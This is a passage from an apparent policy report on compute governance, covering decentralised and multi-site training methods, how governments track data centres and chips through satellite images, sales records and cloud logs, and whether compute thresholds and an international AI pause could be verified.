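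*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the most detailed assessment, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, but that rating doesn't mean a regulator could depend on it. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. Cloud companies could identify large customers and keep records, as some have proposed for training. But inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them from software, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy much more than inspecting a training run does.

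Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code all leave out inference. There are practical reasons for this, since nobody knows in advance how much computation users will use on a model, and the amount varies from user to user. Ord adds that including inference in the present thresholds would shift them from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses.

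Total run-time computation would also be a poor guide to danger. A run of 50 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes at most about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Such a run might be enough to break into a company's network, but a popular chatbot answering billions of harmless questions would far exceed any limit low enough to catch that run. And if someone runs an open model on their own chips, there is no provider to count the operations.

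## Can frontier training be spread across many sites or over the internet?

Outsiders can check a developer's compute report partly because large training runs have needed large data centres, which are hard to hide. Some big companies now train a single model across several data centres. Smaller organisations have started training models over the internet, on computers that belong to many different people. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training "distributed" when one company coordinates the work across distant sites, and "decentralised" when many parties contribute computers and nobody is in central control. Other writers, including Epoch AI, often use "decentralised" for both.

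In distributed training, a government can still question a single company, and the sites are usually large. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, each computer may be too small to attract attention, and there may be no company that can stop the run. Kryś and colleagues note that no project had been that decentralised when they wrote, though some developers want to achieve it.

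### Exchanging updates less often

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. At each step, each site calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter. The sites exchange gradients, average them and make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. The next step can't start until the exchange is finished.

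For a model with 10 billion parameters, a gradient stored at 32 bits (4 bytes) per parameter takes up 40 gigabytes. The usual method of exchanging gradients sends about twice that amount, or 80 gigabytes, over each site's connection, which takes about 11 minutes at one gigabit per second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet, needed only about 23 seconds of computation per step. If its sites had exchanged full gradients at every step over such a connection, their chips would have been idle more than 96% of the time.

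Local SGD reduces the traffic by letting each site take many steps alone. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a basic procedure for adjusting parameters.) The sites then average their parameters and continue from the average. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, builds on this idea. After H steps, it measures how far the sites have moved, on average, from their last shared starting point:

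Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ_m is the set site m has reached. Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the plain average. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and applies a second optimiser with momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, reports that this produces much better models than plain averaging.

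The DiLoCo researchers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the difference would be:

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time between exchanges | 23 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| Data per exchange, for each site | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Average data per step | 80 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Data over 100,000 steps | 8 million GB | 16,000 GB |
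| Share of time spent computing, at 1 gigabit per second | 3% | 95% |

Each exchange is still as large as before, so the connection has to carry a burst of 80 gigabytes every few hours. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by sending different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep working.

Developers can also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, instead of 32. This made the updates about 146 times smaller. Participants kept what they had left out and added it to later updates, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

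### What the savings cost

When sites train separately for hours, their copies of the model diverge because each sees different data, and averaging the copies loses some of the progress. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a conventional run to produce an equally good model. The extra operations help regulators a little, because they push a developer's total closer to a compute threshold.

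Sites with different chips also work at different speeds. If the fast sites wait for the slow ones, expensive hardware stands idle. If they don't wait, a slow site sends an update calculated from parameters the others have since changed. *HeLoCo* (2026) found that parts of these stale updates can conflict with the direction the shared model is moving in. Correcting those parts lowered the model's loss by up to 7.5% compared with one standard method that doesn't wait.

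Google's newer system, Decoupled DiLoCo, has a central program that combines updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In Google's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. At least at this scale, a well-equipped company loses very little quality by spreading out training.

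Memory is a harder limit for small participants, because in data parallelism every site must hold the whole model, along with its gradients and the optimiser's records during training. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter for a common set-up. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs 160 gigabytes, which nearly fills one Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre chip. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 terabytes. The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone, but few people could afford to take part. Each participant had to supply at least eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*.

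The alternative is to split the model. In pipeline parallelism, each computer holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the computer with the next layers. A participant then needs only one chip, but the computers have to communicate constantly instead of once every few hundred steps. Developers compensate by compressing the intermediate results, which in the Orion-100B run reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Slow connections are also less of a problem for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between computers but quadruples the computation, so the computers spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

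### Runs so far

The compute figures in this table come from the formula C ≈ 6ND.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 participants with 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
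| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented A100s in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed computers, mostly with consumer chips |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by compute, but used only about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. Its participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. The earlier INTELLECT-1, about a seventh of the size, needed more than eight minutes for each exchange.

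On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. The Import AI newsletter (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

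The Pluralis run is better evidence that ordinary hardware can take part in training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run lasted 40 days, during which computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way. However, the model is small, and the run used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did two years earlier.

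Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least compute. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, had shown that the system worked at that size and stopped the run after about two days to save money. It also chose and rented all the chips itself, so by Kryś and colleagues' definition the run was closer to distributed than decentralised training. Import AI (2025) reported that an earlier system, DiLoCoX, could pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model over connections of one gigabit per second. Slow connections no longer prevent training a 100-billion-parameter model, but training one on trillions of tokens takes far more chips than these projects have had.

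### Will decentralised training catch up?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

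Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because it would take so many chips, but it is fairly optimistic about the engineering. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods to reduce its traffic, and Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression could allow a model eight times as large. Training such a model on proportionally more text would take 64 times the compute. Covenant-72B later came close to that size but was trained on about as much text as INTELLECT-1, so it took only about eight times the compute.

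The largest decentralised network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 1/300 of the effective speed of a frontier data centre. To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI compared them with two older projects. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 operations. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. These comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

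Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, is much more optimistic about how much computing power such networks could gather. Long, who works at Pluralis, agrees that volunteers alone won't supply enough chips, but proposes paying participants with part-ownership of the model. Bitcoin miners, who also work for a reward, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as 350,000 H100s would use at full power. This comparison uses electricity, while Epoch AI's uses the cost of equipment. They give very different results because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI's comparison is the better guide here because anyone training a model would have to pay for the chips as well as the power.

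The legal thresholds are far below the compute used in frontier training. Even a network the size of Folding@home could exceed the European threshold, and one with Bitcoin's budget could exceed the American threshold thirtyfold. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass the European threshold in spring 2027 and the American one around the end of that year. There is little sign of such growth in 2026, since none of the runs in the table exceeds the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

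As algorithms improve, even a network that never reaches 10^25 operations will train more capable models each year. Epoch AI therefore expects decentralised projects to limit which models governments can regulate, if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

### The case for decentralisation

Long argues that decentralised training would reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with leaving its development to a few companies. Supporters of decentralised training want many people to take part openly in building and governing the strongest models. Kryś and colleagues agree that it could help prevent a harmful concentration of power, and add that it could make private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, available for training without the owners having to hand it to an AI company.

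The projects so far have been easy to find. Pluralis gave its run a public dashboard, and Covenant AI coordinated its participants through a blockchain, a record that anyone can inspect. A regulator could learn more about these runs than about most of what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic. But their developers wanted publicity because they needed people to join. A group that already had enough computers could keep its run private.

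Openness also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a run. No single participant can halt a model that belongs to a whole network, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". In Long's proposed design, nobody can extract the complete model from the network either, which protects the participants' investment and would stop a thief from copying the model. But officials who wanted to shut the model down would have to reach enough of the participants, who might live in dozens of countries. Kryś and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to run an ordinary open model on a large scale still needs a data centre, where governments can intervene.

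Parts of these projects are still run centrally. Pluralis operated the program that admitted computers to its training run, along with the services that saved and monitored the model. An authority could have ordered the company to turn them off. Current laws place duties on a developer or provider, so they would be harder to apply to a fully decentralised run. If hundreds of strangers trained a model together, each contributing less than 1% of the operations, it would be unclear who had to report it.

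### Large companies with their own fibre

Companies such as Microsoft and Google can avoid most of these difficulties by connecting their sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. They may do so because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. The run would span 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre linking the sites. In about 100 days, their roughly 3.7 million chips could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times the American threshold.

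In this design, the sites exchange gradients at every step, without DiLoCo. Each step processes about 1.1 billion tokens and takes nearly five seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take no more than 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the gradients takes most of the rest of the quarter second, even with connections that carry six million gigabits per second. The network would cost about $410 million, while the data centres would cost at least $90 billion to build and their servers another $150 billion.

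A much smaller test suggests that exchanging data over long distances need not slow training much. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, using some 3,000 chips in total. Training ran at over 96% of the speed the company had measured at a single site.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. With several sites, the long connections between them can fail, the software is more complicated, and the company needs permits from many local authorities. A single campus would also better suit any future training method that needs more communication. But in the United States, applications to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid were taking over 55 months, and electricity companies are wary of building for one enormous customer. Epoch AI thinks developers will build single sites of up to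 about a gigawatt and connect several sites for runs above 10 gigawatts.

Companies have another reason to make groups of chips less dependent on each other, even inside one data centre. When tens of thousands of chips have to stay synchronised, one failure can stop them all. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Google simulated a run with 2.4 million chips and found that a conventional system would spend 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% if the chips worked in 16 independent groups. So the leading companies are likely to improve these methods whether or not they want to spread their training over long distances.

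Splitting a run among such sites does little to hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would still use 300 megawatts, more than OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was using when Epoch AI wrote. Heim and Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity for frontier training, however many sites they divide it among. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of capacity. Laying thousands of kilometres of cable would also attract attention.

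Reinforcement learning weakens this argument. Computers that generate a model's attempts at a task can work separately and use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 computers that generated attempts. These used four times as much compute as the computers that adjusted the parameters. If reinforcement learning becomes the largest part of frontier training, much of the work could move to ordinary data centres without special cables, where it would look much like answering customers' questions. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, cautioned in the Transformer article that researchers don't yet understand this kind of training well.

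### Deliberate evasion

A developer that wanted to avoid oversight might divide a run among several cloud companies so that none saw the total compute. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. The developer would still have to report the run, but an official could no longer check the total with a single supplier. To detect such a run, cloud companies would probably have to share information about their customers and the traffic between their sites.

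In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could undermine monitoring by spreading out their hardware, but at a cost that rises steeply with the scale of training. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts for unexplained hardware spending, and protecting whistleblowers. Governments could also require owners to register computing clusters based on memory as well as speed, conduct short-notice inspections, and use ordinary intelligence work. Tracking memory helps because a site that trains a full copy of a large model needs a lot of it, even if its chips are slow.

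Restricting the sale of fast networking equipment looks less promising. Ansari cites research showing that developers can now train over connections with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. Kryś and colleagues are less worried that export controls on the chips themselves will weaken. Methods like DiLoCo reduce the communication between chips but not the number of operations, so a country with few chips is still at a disadvantage, and the largest companies can adopt the same methods.

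## What can governments still see of data centres and chips, at home and abroad?

A government that doubts a developer's compute report can compare it with the hardware the developer had. Much of what the public knows about that hardware comes from Epoch AI, which tracks 99 large AI data centres. Including cooling, these centres can draw up to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Governments can find out more because they can demand documents and use their own satellites, but they rely on much the same kinds of evidence.

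### Satellite images, cooling and power

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company statements or permits, then looks at satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate:

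IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI usually has to guess the type of chip from what the company was buying around the time the building opened. It reports the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

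The method also works on sites whose owners don't cooperate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from cleared land to working data centre. Coloured smears on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, but it could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Overhead images don't show how full the racks are, so Epoch AI assumed about 76%, the reported rate for the surrounding development area.

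Satellite images also help to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with official timelines, permits and announcements, and found inconsistencies.

Smaller sites are much easier to miss, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Some larger sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

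Electricity meters measure more directly how hard a site is working, and infrared cameras can find undeclared sites by their heat. However, climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

### Sales and customs records

Governments can use chip sales to estimate total computing capacity without having to find the data centres. Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to count the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The count helps officials judge how much capacity they haven't located, but it doesn't show where any particular chip went.

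A registry could show governments who holds advanced chips. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier, and every owner would have to record its sale, movement or destruction. This is practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could produce chips below 14 nanometres. Ansari thinks a registry is feasible in the near term. Customs records already help investigators identify countries through which restricted chips may be passing. But a registry that started now would not include the millions of chips already sold, which Barnett considers considerably harder to track than new ones.

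### Cloud records and reports from the chips

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. These records come closest to revealing what the chips are doing. In one study that Ansari cites, software used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work.

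Splitting a training run among several providers, known as compute structuring, would also make these records less useful. According to a RAND analysis, a developer could in theory present a run the size of the one used to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Developers that own their chips don't appear in cloud records.

A chip could instead count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the machine's firmware might be able to alter them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything the chip does, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. If chip makers started today, officials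 could start relying on it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It could show that a chip had left the country where its buyer claimed to keep it, but not what the chip was being used for.

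### Capacity is not use

Most of these methods measure how much hardware exists, where it is and who owns it, but not whether the chips are training a model, running one for customers or running experiments. Cloud records can help show which, but only when the customer isn't trying to mislead the provider. Inspectors can visit a site and ask what the chips are being used for, but they can't watch every job.

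Governments may not even know which developer is using a data centre. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The buildings looked the same afterwards, so an official who knew only the owner would have attributed all that compute to xAI instead of Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading AI developers use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, though Epoch AI is much less certain about them. So the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total.

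Epoch AI doesn't break down the computing power used outside the five leaders. Some of it probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating, more than 8 million were used by others. Nearly all of that use may be harmless, but a monitor who watched only the five leaders couldn't tell.

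The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute may rise. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would go from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years, but compute outside the two companies would also grow nearly twelvefold.

### How many chips a training run needs

How much of this hardware matters depends on how many chips a training run takes. An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that frontier training achieves 40% of peak speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip performs:

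1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The same run needs twice as many chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The power column uses the same comment's figure of about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the power used by other equipment.

| Training compute | H100s for 100 days, 8-bit | H100s for 100 days, 16-bit | Power needed (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 14,600 | 29,300 | 22 megawatts |
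| 10^25 FLOP | 1,460 | 2,930 | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 146 | 293 | 0.2 megawatts |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring training runs of 10^22 operations or more, and says that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 in about a week. At that speed per chip, the chip counts in the 8-bit column would be about a quarter lower. Newer chips reduce the counts further, since an Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A developer that can wait 200 days needs half as many chips.

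A training run at the American threshold doesn't need a giant data centre. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, can supply its computers with 1,246 megawatts, more than 50 times what the run requires. The chips for a run of 10^24 operations would fit in 19 ordinary eight-chip servers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, finds that outsiders can detect most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection gets much worse. The study can't rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if their owners conceal them. In 100 days, a site at the top of that range could perform 6.8 × 10^26 operations, almost seven times the American threshold. A run at the European threshold needs so few chips that it might go undetected even if its owner made no effort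 to hide it.

### Chinese, smuggled and rented chips

China has much less compute than the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei is keeping its chips for the Chinese market, which makes them less likely to spread to other countries soon.

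This gap matters in a race for the frontier, but China has enough chips to exceed a fixed compute threshold. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. At 40% of peak speed, the Horinger site alone could perform 5.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and it would pass the American threshold even at 10%. Chinese developers are also gaining experience with domestic chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them.

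Imported chips could add much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million H200s, a more recent Nvidia chip, in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Legal exports leave a record of the buyer, which smuggled chips often lack. Ansari cites an assessment that there is relatively little smuggling, but even a thousandth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 20,000, enough for a training run above 10^26 operations.

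Chinese companies can also rent chips remotely, both from American companies and from providers in third countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that the United States sets no limit on how much compute customers can use this way, even on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Researchers have a reasonable estimate of the chips inside China, but not of the amount Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Cloud providers apparently don't give that figure to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a rule that would make cloud providers identify their customers. The rule would need no new technology and would revive a requirement from the revoked Executive Order 14110.

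Compute thresholds in American or European law can cover some training abroad. A Chinese developer that offers a covered model in the European Union has duties under the AI Act wherever it trained the model. The Commission can request information and impose fines, but it can't easily inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It has a similar problem with American developers, because Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. American states can also regulate foreign companies that do business there, but would struggle to check their records abroad. None of these laws gives officials a practical way to learn about a model that a foreign company or army trains and uses entirely in its own country.

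### The closing window

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. In the plan it considers, countries agree to ban training runs above a compute threshold. They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, but leave smaller clusters unmonitored. They also send all new chips to the monitored centres and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective.

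As better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, officials can lower the limit for monitored sites. But the lower limit won't apply to an unmonitored cluster, even if it is large enough to train the model. Governments would then have to monitor smaller clusters too, which means more owners and more intrusive inspections. Barnett expects this approach to become unworkable eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

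Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, which 14,600 H100s can perform in 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that detection will get much worse below 10,000 H100s. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a 100-day run will need fewer than 10,000 within three months and about 400 after two years. Even if it falls only threefold a year, about 1,600 will be enough after two years.

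Governments could lose sight of large training runs sooner if developers adopt training methods that need little communication between data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting data centres whose chips are too few or too slow for large training runs, but warns that distributed training could allow developers to combine exempt sites for such runs.

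Barnett emphasises training because a finished model is far harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parameters of the best open models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone with access can copy them. A government also has no reliable way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

The paper gives no date for the window closing, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model will take or how much untracked hardware is too much. It therefore recommends acting early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent chips in the cloud rather than own them, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. Many of these steps would be useful even to a government that never wants to halt AI development. Barnett acknowledges that the full system is less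 relevant to laws based on liability or company reports, which can tolerate far more undetected violations than a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### Frontier developers still need vast sites

A company that wants to lead the field needs too many chips to hide in a small building, however little compute its final training runs take. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the speed used in the table, a million could perform 6.8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, 68 times the American threshold of 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and it needs the rest of its compute for research and for serving customers.

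Spending on this scale is hard to hide. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Officials can therefore still identify the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and question them or send inspectors.

This is a good reason to keep watching large data centres, but doing so mostly helps officials find developers they already know about. They still can't tell which of a company's many training runs produced a dangerous model. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a group that only wants to match last year's frontier, because it can use published methods instead of running thousands of experiments and may have no customers to serve.

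### How long could a pause be verified?

A group like that would matter most during an international pause. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would regulate AI together and check each other's data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the two countries would track 98.5% of chips. The plan assumes that untracked compute would take ten years to grow large enough to be a problem. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the reasoning is that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

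If 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were untracked, those 300,000 could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twenty times the American threshold. They would probably belong to many owners, and gathering them in one project would risk discovery. Still, the plan works only if dangerous models need far more compute than a secret project could collect. The comparison with open projects is also less reassuring during a pause, which would stop those projects and give a secret project time to catch up.

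Anthropic's disclosure made that gap look smaller. backslashN pointed out the next day that Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, an unmonitored cluster might be large enough much sooner, or might be already. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than modelled in the plan, so a pause couldn't last as long.

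How much shorter the window would be depends on how wrong the earlier estimates were. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated number of chips behind the Opus 4 models. If estimates for dangerous models were also twice too high, a secret project would catch up sooner by however long the required compute takes to halve. That is less than five months if it falls sixfold a year, or a full year if restrictions on research slow the fall to twofold. In either case, most of a ten-year window would remain.

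Nesov replied in the thread that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov estimated that matching Fable 5 with newer methods would still take about 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or some 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. A facility of that size is within the range that *How to Catch a GPU* says a determined owner might hide.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a secret project is less worrying than the agreement breaking down and countries openly resuming development. Inspectors would already know where most of the data centres were, but that wouldn't by itself stop a government from using them. The paper therefore proposes that countries prepare ways to limit each other's compute before an agreement fails.

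## Can compute thresholds be repaired?

As training compute becomes a less reliable sign of what a model can do, lawmakers could stop using it or try to repair the rules that depend on it. The main proposed repairs are to change the compute threshold, let it adjust as the technology changes, regulate developers by their size, or make owners register large computing clusters.

### Should the law use compute at all?

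Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain for thresholds to work well. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on the essay, contrasts AI with medicine and aviation, where a threshold such as low birth weight has a direct and well-documented link to harm. Cohere sees no such link in AI. Data, architecture and post-training also affect what a model can do, and its risk depends partly on where and how people use it.

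Part of Cohere's evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had over 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on more than four times as much text, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. That is still a large saving for models released less than a year apart.

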